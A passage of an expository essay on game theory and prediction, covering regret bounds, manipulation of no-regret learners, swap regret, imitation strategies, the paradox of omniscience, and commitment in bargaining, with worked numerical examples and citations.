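For two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.017 a round, or 167 in total. The learning rate is then about 0.008, so an action's weight grows by less than one percent each time its payoff is 1. The bound rises slowly with the number of actions, reaching only 0.053 a round for a thousand. The number of rounds matters more. Over 100 rounds, the bound for two actions is 0.17 a round, which is too loose to be much help, and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

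A learner often sees only the payoff of the action it chose. It can then estimate the other payoffs by occasionally trying every action and giving more weight to the results of actions it rarely tries. If the learner had a 10 percent chance of playing an action, played it and received a payoff of 0.5, it records 5 for that action and 0 for the others. These records are correct on average. Exp3, a rule of this kind, has a regret bound of 2.63h √((k ln k)/n), or about 0.031 in the example with 10,000 rounds.

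### What low regret secures in a zero-sum game

In the earlier version of matching pennies, Row wins 2 if both show heads, wins 1 if both show tails and loses 1 otherwise. Row's safe mix guarantees an average of 0.2 a round. If Row doesn't know this mix and uses exponential weights for 10,000 rounds, its expected regret is at most 0.05 a round, given that its payoffs have a range of 3.

Whatever Column's overall frequency of heads in the match, the minimax theorem implies that at least one of Row's actions would have averaged 0.2 or more against it. With the learning rule, Row therefore averages at least 0.15, which is 0.05 less than the safe mix guarantees. But if Column always shows heads, Row averages at least 1.95, whereas the safe mix would still average only 0.2.

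A predictor can still profit a little from knowing the rule. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, calculated the most an opponent can earn against exponential weights in a zero-sum game. In a continuous-time version, the opponent's total exceeds the value of the game by at most (ln k)/η, where k is the number of the learner's actions and η plays the role of the learning rate. The opponent makes this gain before the learner finds its best response. When the game is played in separate rounds, the opponent can also profit because the learner reacts late. With a suitable learning rate, both gains become negligible per round as the game gets longer.

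By the same reasoning, low regret in a general-sum game still keeps the learner's average payoff near or above its security level, but it doesn't limit what the predictor can earn.

### Leading a learner through phases

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a predictor can always earn close to its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner. This value is the most the predictor could get by committing to a strategy first. To earn it, the predictor only has to play the same mixed strategy every round until the learner settles on the best response. In some games, the predictor can earn more by changing its strategy partway through.

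In the paper's example, the predictor chooses the row and its payoff comes first. (The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.)

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The predictor would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But a learner who expects Bottom plays Middle, and the predictor then loses 2. Right is a best response only if the predictor plays Top at least half the time, and the predictor's average payoff when the learner plays Right is then at most 0. The predictor's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

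Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds. For simplicity, let the learner follow the leader, starting with Left. The predictor plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The last column shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned since the start of the game.

| Rounds | Predictor plays | Learner plays | Predictor earns | Learner earns | Running totals for Left, Middle, Right |
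|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

During the first half, the learner's total for Middle falls very low. Middle is the best response throughout the second half, but its total catches up with Right's only at the end. The predictor averages 0.9 a round in a game where no fixed strategy could earn it more than 0.

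The learner has no regret, because it earned a total of 0 and no single action would have earned more. It also received its security level, which is 0 in this game, so it could not have detected a problem by checking the guarantees in the previous section.

The plan works against any *mean-based* rule, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total is clearly behind another's. Exponential weights is mean-based but shifts gradually from one action to the next, so the predictor needs a longer game. Deng and colleagues proved that the predictor's average can still come arbitrarily close to 1 a round.

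Finding the best plan is much harder. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best sequence of moves against a mean-based learner in a general-sum game. This holds even if the method can use mixed strategies and is tailored to the learner's exact rule. The result does little to protect the learner, though, because a predictor can exploit it with a simpler plan, such as the two-phase plan above, which takes a few lines of arithmetic.

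### Swap regret

A learner can protect itself by measuring its mistakes separately for each action. For all the rounds in which it played a given action, it finds the single action that would have earned the most and calculates how much more it would have earned by playing that instead. The sum of these gains over all actions is its *swap regret*.

In the example, the learner would have gained 1 more per round by playing Middle instead of Right in rounds 551 to 1,000. Its swap regret is therefore 450, an average of 0.45 over all 1,000 rounds, although its ordinary regret is zero. A learner using a no-swap-regret rule would compare Right and Middle only on the rounds in which it played Right. Middle's losses in the first half wouldn't count, so the learner would soon move to Middle, and the predictor would lose 2 a round for most of the second half.

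Deng and colleagues proved that a predictor can't earn noticeably more than its Stackelberg value over a long game against any learner with low swap regret. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's move. In the rounds where the learner played Right, we can treat the frequencies of the predictor's moves as a mixed strategy. If swap regret is low, Right must be nearly a best response to this mixed strategy, because otherwise the learner would have gained a lot by replacing Right with another move. So in those rounds the predictor earned about what it would have earned by committing to that mixed strategy and letting the learner respond with Right. By definition, no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to the rounds where the learner played Left or Middle.

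Any no-regret rule gives this protection to a learner with only two actions. In hindsight, the learner could have replaced heads with tails, replaced tails with heads, or done both, and the gain from doing both is the sum of the other two gains. A no-regret rule keeps each of those two gains small, so swap regret is low too, which is why the example needs three columns.

With more actions, the learner can build a no-swap-regret rule by running one copy of an ordinary no-regret rule for each action, using a method by Blum and Mansour that Hartline explains. Each copy searches for a better replacement for its action and outputs a mixed strategy. The learner then finds probabilities over the actions that stay the same when it uses them to pick a copy and draws an action from that copy's mixed strategy.

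Suppose there are two actions, heads and tails. The heads copy proposes heads 90 percent of the time, and the tails copy proposes it 30 percent of the time. The learner should show heads with probability 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. After the round, each copy receives the payoffs multiplied by the probability that the learner picked that copy. With a suitable learning rule for the copies, swap regret is at most 2h √((k ln k)/n). For three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.036 per round, compared with 0.021 for ordinary regret.

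Low swap regret is also necessary for full protection. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved that if some sequence of payoffs gives a learning rule a total swap regret of R, there is a game in which an opponent can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg value over the same number of rounds. They construct this game to exploit the rule, so a learner with high swap regret may still be safe in the game it actually plays.

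Even a small regret can be valuable to the predictor. In another of Hartline's examples, the learner loses a small amount, say 0.05, by playing Left instead of Right, and the predictor gains 1. The predictor's Stackelberg value is 0, but a learner with swap regret of 0.02 a round could play Left 40 percent of the time, giving the predictor an average of 0.4. The cap keeps the predictor's average payoff near its Stackelberg value only once the learner's regret per round is small compared with what it loses from each mistake.

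The protection also weakens when the learner has private information that changes from round to round, such as how much a buyer wants today's item. Hartline recounts a 2018 result by Mark Braverman and colleagues that a seller facing a buyer with a mean-based rule can extract nearly everything the buyer would have been willing to pay, which is more than the best fixed price would bring in. Mansour and colleagues found that running a separate no-swap-regret rule for each possible state of the buyer's information isn't always enough to prevent manipulation. They give a stronger condition that is enough, but their rule for meeting it becomes impractical when there are many states.

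### What the cap leaves for the learner

A learner that caps the predictor at its Stackelberg value can still get a bad deal. Suppose the used-car buyer from the previous section is a dealer who buys a similar car from the same seller every week, always at an asking price of 9,900 dollars. The dealer gains 100 dollars by accepting and nothing by refusing, so under a no-swap-regret rule the dealer learns to accept, and the seller keeps nearly all of the gain from each sale.

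The dealer might have got a better price by refusing for a few weeks, but neither kind of regret counts this. Both compare the learner's actions with alternatives *against the same moves by the opponent*, so they leave out how the opponent would have reacted.

For the same reason, a learner can miss gains that a player who commits would get. In Conitzer's example from the first section, a row player using a no-regret rule ends up playing Up and earning 1 a round, although it could earn almost 2.5 by committing to a mix. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), games in which a player does substantially worse with a no-swap-regret rule than with its own Stackelberg strategy are relatively common.

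The stronger guarantee can also reduce a player's earnings against opponents who aren't trying to manipulate anyone. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026) tested learning rules in auctions, pricing games and standard matrix games. Players who switched from a no-regret rule to a no-swap-regret rule usually earned less, and their opponents usually earned more, mainly because the no-swap-regret rule learned more slowly. Raising its learning rate gave promising results, so part of the loss may come from how people usually set up these rules.

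A learner may be able to do better than the cap suggests by hiding its payoffs. To find its Stackelberg strategy, the predictor has to know how the learner will respond, which depends on those payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes a learner that accepts a limited amount of regret to make its payoffs harder to infer. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that such a learner can imitate a player with completely different payoffs. The learner punishes the predictor for playing anything close to the Stackelberg strategy and otherwise follows a no-swap-regret rule. This can lead even a predictor with correct advice to abandon that strategy. Each punishment also lowers the learner's own payoff, so it can't keep punishing forever without losing its low regret.

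No rule guarantees low regret when the learner has a limited budget. An advertiser with a fixed monthly budget, for example, must decide whether to bid now or save the money for better opportunities that may never come. Whichever it chooses, an opponent who controls the sequence of opportunities can make the other choice look much better in hindsight. Fikioris and colleagues show that the learner can still prevent manipulation. Under their rule, no opponent can earn much more than it could with a preset plan of at most two phases, each using a fixed mixed strategy. The learner also does nearly as well as its budget allows whenever the opponent keeps to one mixed strategy for long stretches.

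### Several learners facing one predictor

An online marketplace may host many sellers whose programs set prices, while its owner sees all of them. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) found in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that the sellers can all have low swap regret and still be open to manipulation as a group.

In their example, two learners and a predictor each choose 0 or 1. A learner earns 1 if it matches the predictor, and the predictor earns 1 if the learners' choices differ. Both learners use the same no-swap-regret rule and draw their actions independently.

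If the predictor plays a fixed mixed strategy, one of its actions will usually be ahead in the count, even if it flips a fair coin. Both learners shift toward that action, so they agree more often. If the predictor instead alternates between 0 and 1, the count stays balanced. The learners keep choosing nearly at random and disagree about half the time, so the predictor earns more than it would with any fixed mixed strategy.

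The proof establishes a tiny gain, on the order of 0.00001 a round, but it doesn't vanish as the game gets longer. The learners aren't much worse off, since each matches the predictor about half the time whether the predictor alternates or flips a fair coin. The cap on the predictor's gain fails because, with two learners, the predictor can profit from how their actions vary together, while each learner's swap regret measures only its own choices.

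Collina and colleagues give a set of rules that does protect the group. In every round, each learner computes the same Nash equilibrium of an artificial game and privately draws its action from its own part of that equilibrium. In this game, the learners have their real payoffs, and the predictor's payoffs come from a running record of how far play has drifted from what would happen if the predictor kept to one strategy and the learners were in equilibrium with each other. The learners need to know each other's payoffs but not the predictor's. If one learner breaks the rules in a way that affects another's results, the other can detect this and switch to an individual no-swap-regret rule, which preserves its own guarantee.

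The learners can't avoid this computation in general. Collina and colleagues proved that fast rules giving joint protection and low regret in every game could be used to approximate Nash equilibria quickly, which would give a fast randomized method for every problem in PPAD. The learners could avoid the problem by sharing a secret source of randomness and acting as a single player, but competing sellers may not trust each other enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what competitors may share.

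### Imitation

In some games, a player can use an even simpler rule, *imitate-if-better*, which needs no randomness. The player copies the opponent's last action if the opponent earned more in that round, and otherwise repeats their own. The player doesn't need to know the payoff table, but has to see what the opponent did and earned.

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Once Beaten, Never Again*, tested this rule against a clairvoyant opponent, who knows the imitator's first move and every later reaction. They proved that in a large class of symmetric games, the opponent's total payoff cannot exceed the imitator's by more than the largest payoff difference possible in a single round, however long the game lasts.

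Their example is Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the imitator starts by swerving. If the opponent goes straight, it earns 4 and the imitator earns 1, so the opponent leads by 3. The imitator then copies the opponent and goes straight from then on. The opponent can't increase its lead, because going straight gives both players 0 and swerving gives the imitator 3 more than the opponent.

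The result covers *exact potential games*. A symmetric two-player game qualifies if we can give each action a fixed score so that the difference between the players' payoffs always equals the difference between their actions' scores. In Chicken, going straight has a score of 3 and swerving has a score of 0. The class includes every symmetric game with two actions per player, as well as standard models of public goods and of competition between two firms.

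The opponent earns more than the imitator only when it plays an action with a higher score, and the imitator then copies that action. To get ahead again, the opponent needs an action with a still higher score. If the available scores are 0, 1 and 3 and the imitator starts at 0, the opponent can lead by 1 in one round and by 2 in the next. It then has no higher score to move to, and its total lead is 3. The imitator never goes back to a lower score, so the opponent can't repeat these gains.

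Rock-paper-scissors has no such ladder, because every move loses to another. An opponent who knows the rule can play paper against the imitator's rock, then scissors against its paper, then rock against its scissors, and win every round. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Unbeatable imitation*, proved that an opponent can build an unlimited lead over the imitator only if the differences in payoff contain a cycle of this kind.

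The same limit on the opponent's lead applies to *tit-for-tat*, which always copies the opponent's last action, whether or not that action did better. But for tit-for-tat, the limit holds in fewer games. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013) proved in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* that exact potential games are the only symmetric two-player games where it holds.

In one game outside the class, A beats B by 1, C beats A by 1 and C beats B by 10. An opponent who repeatedly cycles through A, B and C against tit-for-tat loses 1 twice and wins 10 once, for a net lead of 8 every three rounds. Imitate-if-better is safe in this game because it never leaves C once it gets there.

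These results limit how far the opponent can get ahead, but the imitator can still earn very little. In Chicken, if the opponent goes straight in the first round and never swerves, both players earn 0 from the second round on. The imitator trails by only 3 points in total, but it earns less than its security level, the 1 point a round it could guarantee by always swerving. An opponent who cares about its own earnings would do better to swerve every time, which gives both players 3 points a round.

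The prisoner's dilemma is also an exact potential game, so an extortioner can't outscore tit-for-tat by more than 5 points in total, and their long-run averages must be equal. Under the extortion strategy described in the previous section, the extortioner's average exceeds 1 by three times as much as the other player's does. The averages can therefore be equal only if both are 1. Tit-for-tat prevents the extortioner from profiting, but both players get less than the 3 per round they would average by cooperating.

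## When does being predicted help the weaker side?

In Chicken, the driving game from the previous section, a driver can win because the other driver is the better predictor. Each driver earns 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 4.

Suppose one driver is a perfect predictor and the weaker driver knows it. If the weaker driver decides to swerve, the predictor foresees this and goes straight, so the weaker driver earns 1. If the weaker driver decides to go straight, the predictor foresees that too and swerves, because swerving earns it 1 and crashing earns it 0. The weaker driver then earns 4, and should therefore go straight.

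Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a 1983 book chapter, uses the term *paradox of omniscience* for cases where being predicted helps the weaker player. There are 78 different games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst without ties. In six of them, including Chicken, the weaker player gets their best outcome and the omniscient player does worse, provided the weaker player knows the other is omniscient. All six have two equilibria in fixed actions, and each player prefers a different one. The weaker player in effect moves first and so can choose between them.

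In two more of the 78 games, the predictor again does worse than the weaker player, but both miss an outcome they would prefer. The weaker player avoids the action that could lead to it, because the predictor would foresee that action and choose a response that suits only the predictor.

In an earlier example, Column, the better forecaster, correctly predicted that Row would give in after ten rounds and got its preferred equilibrium. Row adjusted in that game, but in Chicken the predictor adjusts, because it treats the other driver's decision as settled and chooses its best response.

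### The demand game

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a bargaining game that Slepnev described in 2011. A person and a computer program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each side gets its own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing.

The program can simulate the person perfectly. The person can't simulate the program but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor, and so writes 9. The program foresees this. It can earn a dollar by writing 1 and nothing by writing more, so it writes 1. (Writing 10 would be riskier for the person, because the program would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to cooperate.)

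The program gets less money because the person knows about its foresight. Foresight alone doesn't harm it, since once the person has written 9, a program that couldn't foresee this and wrote 5 would get nothing. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that greater predictive power can harm an agent. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post about the game, points out that the result would be the same if one player openly showed their move and left the room before the other chose.

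The person needs to know that the program will predict the number and would choose one dollar over none, but doesn't need to understand how the program works.

### A simple program against an unlimited opponent

In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) found a similar advantage in games that repeat forever. The weaker player in their model is a *finite automaton*, a program with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's action determines the next state. Tit-for-tat, for example, needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The opponent has unlimited memory and computing power, and both players care about their long-run average payoff.

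Gilboa and Samet assume that the automaton is *connected*, meaning that the opponent can lead it from any state to any other. This rules out a program that defects forever after the opponent defects once. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, call such strategies "vengeful". An opponent who doesn't know which program it faces can't safely experiment on a vengeful one, because the experiment may trigger permanent punishment.

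If the automaton is connected, the unlimited player has a *dominant strategy*, which does at least as well as any other strategy whatever automaton it faces. The player can try out sequences of moves until it knows how the automaton behaves, then repeat the cycle of moves with the highest average payoff. It can't be sure how many states the automaton has, so it has to test longer sequences from time to time. But if it tests less and less often, the payoff lost to testing disappears from the long-run average. No test does permanent damage, because the unlimited player can always lead the automaton back to an earlier state.

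The unlimited player will learn any connected automaton and play the best response to it, so the automaton's designer can choose the one that earns the most against that response. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail".

The payoffs in this prisoner's dilemma are the same as before. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The following automaton has five states.

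| State | Automaton's action | Next state if opponent cooperates | Next state if opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Cooperate | Greedy | Penance 1 |
| Greedy | Defect | Fair | Penance 1 |
| Penance 1 | Defect | Penance 2 | Penance 1 |
| Penance 2 | Defect | Penance 3 | Penance 1 |
| Penance 3 | Defect | Fair | Penance 1 |

An opponent who always cooperates earns 3 and 0 in alternate rounds, which averages 1.5. One who always defects soon earns only 1 a round. One who defects in the Fair state earns 5 but then has to cooperate for three rounds at 0 to return to that state, which averages 1.25. No other cycle does better than 1.5, so the unlimited player always cooperates, and the automaton averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4.

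A greedier automaton could cooperate in only slightly more than a third of the rounds. It would then average almost 4.33 per round, while the unlimited player would average barely more than the 1 it could get by always defecting. This automaton resembles the extortion strategy in an earlier section, but it needs no randomness.

In a repeated zero-sum game, by contrast, the unlimited player can hold any finite automaton, connected or not, to its security level. The automata in this model don't randomize, so their security level in matching pennies is a loss of 1 per round.

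Fortnow and Whang attribute the difference between the two games to whether the automaton can reward or punish its opponent. In matching pennies it cannot, because an opponent who foresees its next move wins 1 whether that move is heads or tails. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent can earn 5 when the automaton cooperates but at most 1 when it defects, so the automaton can make its cooperation depend on what the opponent did earlier.

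The automaton also has to be easy for the opponent to learn. Fortnow and Whang describe one that defects until the opponent plays a particular sequence of moves, like a password, and then begins to cooperate. With 21 states, the password is 20 moves long. Whatever search method the opponent uses, some password of that length will take more than a million rounds to find. Learning an automaton is much faster in matching pennies, where the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the number of states.

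In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent no longer has a dominant strategy if the weaker side can be any program that runs in polynomial time. Fortnow and Whang prove that against at least one such program, no computable strategy comes close to the best possible response. Such a program is hard to exploit, but its opponent may also fail to find the response the program was designed to elicit. A weaker reasoner that wants to benefit from being predictable should therefore keep its strategy simple.

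### When both sides gain

In the paradox of omniscience and Gilboa and Samet's blackmail, the weaker side benefits at the predictor's expense, but in other games good predictions help both sides. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, study games in which the predictor correctly predicts the weaker player's choice with probability p and plays the best response to the prediction. The weaker player knows p but not the prediction.

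One example is game 46. We can think of the weaker player as a contractor who either works carefully or cuts corners, and the predictor as a client who either accepts the work or pays for an expensive inspection. The payoffs are ranks, with 4 the best, and the contractor's is listed first.

| | Client accepts | Client inspects |
|---|---|---|
| **Contractor works carefully** | 3, 4 | 2, 1 |
| **Contractor cuts corners** | 4, 2 | 1, 3 |

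Without prediction, at least one player would gain by switching from any given cell of the payoff table. In the mixed equilibrium, the contractor works carefully a quarter of the time, the client accepts half the time, and each gets an average payoff of 2.5.

Now suppose the client predicts with accuracy p. A careful contractor earns 3 if the client predicts correctly and 2 if not. A contractor who cuts corners earns 1 if the client predicts correctly and 4 if not. The averages are

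- careful work: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p
- cutting corners: p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p.

The contractor does better by working carefully if 2 + p > 4 − 3p, which means p > 1/2. The contractor then averages 2 + p and the client 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, so both do better than in equilibrium. At 75 percent accuracy, the contractor averages 2.75 and the client 3.25.

The threshold rises with the value of getting away with poor work. If that is worth 9 to the contractor instead of 4, cutting corners is worth 9 − 8p on average. Careful work is then better only if 2 + p > 9 − 8p, which means p must exceed 7/9, or about 78 percent.

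The same calculation works for other games. Suppose an action pays the weaker player a if the predictor foresees it and b if not, and the alternative pays c if the predictor foresees it and d if not. If a is greater than c and d is greater than b, the action is the better choice when

p > (d − b) / [(d − b) + (a − c)].

The numerator is how much the weaker player loses by taking the action instead of the alternative when the forecast is wrong, and a − c is how much it gains when the forecast is right.

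| Game | Action | a, b | Alternative | c, d | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Work carefully | 3, 2 | Cut corners | 1, 4 | 50% |
| Contractor, temptation of 9 | Work carefully | 3, 2 | Cut corners | 1, 9 | 78% |
| Demand game, asking for 1 or 2 of 3 dollars | Ask for 2 | 2, 0 | Ask for 1 | 1, 1 | 50% |
| Chicken | Go straight | 4, 0 | Swerve | 1, 3 | 50% |
| Chicken, crash worth −100 | Go straight | 4, −100 | Swerve | 1, 3 | 97% |

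The last row shows why the paradox of omniscience calls for caution in dangerous situations. If a crash is bad enough, going straight makes sense only for a driver who is almost certain that the other driver can foresee it.

Brams and Kilgour find eight games in which sufficiently accurate prediction leads both players to a good outcome that isn't an equilibrium. Five of these, including game 46, have no equilibrium in fixed actions. With ranks as payoffs, the accuracy threshold for these five is 1/2. In the other three, where the threshold is 3/4, the weaker player has an action that is better whatever the predictor does, but using it leads to an equilibrium that is worse for both. In all eight games, the predictor ranks the good outcome at least as high as the weaker player does.

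The prisoner's dilemma isn't one of the eight. In a single round, the predictor defects whatever it forecasts, so the weaker player gains nothing by choosing an action for the predictor to foresee.

The model treats the predictor's accuracy as fixed, which is a serious limitation. When undetected poor work is worth 9 and the client predicts correctly 60 percent of the time, a contractor who always cuts corners averages 4.2, compared with 3 for careful work under a perfect predictor. But a client who saw this contractor cut corners on every job would soon predict more accurately. The thresholds therefore fit a single encounter better than a long relationship.

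How the model applies to history also depends on the ranks. Brams and Kilgour treat the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as one of the eight games, with the United States predicting that the Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles after a blockade. They base the American ranks on statements by John and Robert Kennedy. The usual ranks make the crisis a game of Chicken, in which American foresight would have favored the Soviet Union, and Brams and Kilgour acknowledge that nobody can verify that those ranks are right.

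### The leader's advantage

A weaker player whose strategy the other side can foresee is in the position of a *leader*, who commits to a strategy before the other player responds. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004, the earlier report version of their work) shows that the leader's payoff is a single number in most games and a range in exceptional ones, where ties matter.

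Their comparison of commitment with equilibrium play, described in the first section, also covers *correlated equilibria*, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring it. A traffic light does something similar for drivers at a crossroads. In most games, the leader earns at least as much by committing as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium, so even a well-designed mediator can't get the leader a higher payoff than commitment does.

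As in Conitzer's example, the leader earns more if the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land. Suppose the contractor in game 46 works carefully on slightly more than a quarter of jobs, chosen at random, and the client knows this proportion but can't tell which jobs they are. The client then earns slightly more by accepting than by inspecting, so it accepts every time. The contractor averages almost 3.75, and the client averages about 2.5, as it does in equilibrium.

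If the client can foresee the quality of each job, the contractor earns 3 from a careful job and 1 from a poor one, and so does best by always working carefully. The client then earns 4. Both still gain from prediction, but the contractor would rather keep the coin hidden.

Von Stengel and Zamir's result doesn't promise anything to the player who responds. In Chicken, the leader's advantage leaves the other driver with 1.

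### What the weaker side needs to know about the predictor

In Chicken, the weaker driver gets most of the benefit of being predicted only if it knows about the predictor's ability. If neither driver can predict the other, each swerves half the time in the mixed equilibrium and gets an average payoff of 2. If one driver secretly becomes a perfect predictor while the other keeps to the same mix, they never crash. Each then gets 4 half the time and 1 the other half, so both gain, averaging 2.5. If the weaker driver learns about the prediction, it goes straight every time and earns 4, while the predictor's payoff falls to 1, so the predictor has a good reason to hide its ability.

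A predictor can also reverse the advantage by committing first. If it throws its steering wheel out of the window before the weaker driver decides, the weaker driver can only swerve or crash. The weaker driver's plan to go straight worked only if the predictor could still swerve.

The predictor may also care about more than the payoffs in the table. In the demand game, a predictor willing to give up a dollar to leave a greedy person with nothing won't write 1. Another commenter on the forum post points out that a strong enough wish to punish changes the effective payoffs, and therefore the game.

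Reputation can have the same effect even if the predictor cares only about money. Rejecting a demand for $9 costs the predictor $1 today. If the rejection persuades a later person to ask for $5 instead, the predictor gets $5 rather than $1, a gain of $4. Rejection is therefore profitable on average if it has more than a one in four chance of changing one later demand. A company with thousands of customers has many later demands to influence, so a customer shouldn't expect it to give in as the program does in the one-off game.

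### A predictor that rejects greedy demands

The program in the demand game loses because it accepts whatever the person leaves it. A more sophisticated predictor could adopt a policy of rejecting greedy demands, even though each rejection costs it a dollar at the time.

Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail example to show why a policy like this can help. An AI system trades on the stock market, and a researcher who can predict it perfectly considers releasing a computer virus. Once the virus is out, the system and the researcher each lose at least 150 million dollars unless the system pays the researcher 100 million. The researcher releases the virus only after becoming confident that the system will pay.

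If the trading system decides what to do after the virus is released, it pays, because losing 100 million is better than losing 150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the system instead follows the policy that is best overall, it refuses to pay, and the researcher, foreseeing the refusal, doesn't release the virus.

In this example, being predictable protects the trading system. A system that refuses loses 150 million whenever the researcher wrongly expects it to pay, and a system that pays loses 100 million whenever the researcher is right. By the threshold formula, refusing is the better policy if the researcher predicts correctly more than 60 percent of the time and acts on each prediction.

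Now suppose the predictor in the demand game writes 5 if it foresees a demand of 5 or less. If it foresees a higher demand, it writes a number so high that neither side gets anything. The table gives the person's payoff first.

| | Predictor accepts any demand up to 9 | Predictor rejects demands above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Person knows the policy and responds to it** | 9, 1 | 5, 5 |
| **Person writes 9 regardless** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

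If a fraction g of people write 9 regardless of the policy, both sides get nothing whenever the rejecting predictor faces one of them. That predictor therefore averages 5(1 − g), compared with 1 for a predictor that accepts. Rejecting is more profitable unless at least 80 percent of people ignore the policy.

The predictor can reduce this waste by rejecting only some greedy demands. If it accepts a demand of 9 with probability 0.55, that demand yields 0.55 × 9 = 4.95 on average, slightly less than the 5 available from a fair demand. A person who knows this has no reason to be greedy. If a person makes the greedy demand because they don't know the policy, the predictor still accepts it more than half the time.

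These policies work only if they can influence the person's choice. Soares and Fallenstein's program chooses its policy in advance but still writes 1. The person in their story can't work out the program's policy and writes 9 because of the program's reputation as a predictor. Rejecting that demand would cost the program a dollar without changing what the person wrote. Soares and Fallenstein compare the person's inability to predict the program to a "first mover advantage".

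A perfect predictor could accept greedy demands only from people who couldn't have known its policy. But people would then gain by avoiding information about the policy, so the predictor would have a reason to reject greedy demands from anyone who had deliberately stayed ignorant. A person who expected this would do better to find out the policy and demand 5. A person who didn't expect it would still demand 9, and both sides would get nothing.

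The outcome can be worse if both sides try to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options arose, including whether someone created them maliciously. Such agents can end up in disaster if they commit too soon. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. If neither learns of the other's commitment in time to change its own, the demands add up to 120 percent and neither successor can back down.

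## When do commitments and bright-line rules protect?

Being predicted accurately doesn't help a weaker reasoner that will give in. The used-car seller in an earlier section could ask for 9,900 dollars because the buyer would have paid up to 10,000. Bluffing doesn't help against a seller who knows this, but the buyer can change the forecast by changing what they will actually do. Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that the ability to bind oneself can give a bargainer power over an opponent.

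### A buyer's maximum price

In Schelling's example, a house is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer who wants to pay no more than 16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit 5,000 dollars if they pay more than 16,000. Paying 16,001 dollars for the house would then cost the buyer 21,001 in total, which is more than it is worth to them. The buyer can truthfully say that 16,000 is the limit, and a seller who forecasts well will see that it is true.

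A small forfeit wouldn't work. If it were $3,000, the buyer would still gain by paying anything below $17,000, so the seller could ask for slightly less than that and leave the buyer with almost nothing. The forfeit has to be at least $4,000, which is what the buyer gains by paying $16,000.

The buyer can choose a limit without forecasting this particular seller. Suppose the buyer knows only that the seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anywhere from $12,000 to $20,000. The seller, who knows the buyer's limit, either asks for exactly that amount or doesn't sell.

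| Buyer's limit | Chance of a sale | Buyer's gain from a sale | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 25% | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| 16,000 | 50% | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 18,000 | 75% | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| None (20,000) | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The best limit is 16,000 dollars. With it, the buyer loses half of the possible sales, including some at 17,000 dollars that both sides would have welcomed, but without a limit the seller would keep the whole gain from every sale.

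### Making a commitment hold

A commitment works only if the other side believes it, learns of it in time and can't easily get it reversed. Schelling's bet is weak on the last point. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Betting with many people makes this harder, because the seller has to negotiate with all of them.

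Another way to commit is to send an agent with narrow instructions. If a board of directors has authorized its agent to pay at most 16,000 dollars and can't meet again for months, the seller can't persuade anyone to pay more. A player can also physically remove an option. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults and trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks. A robber who reads the sign first has no reason to threaten the driver.

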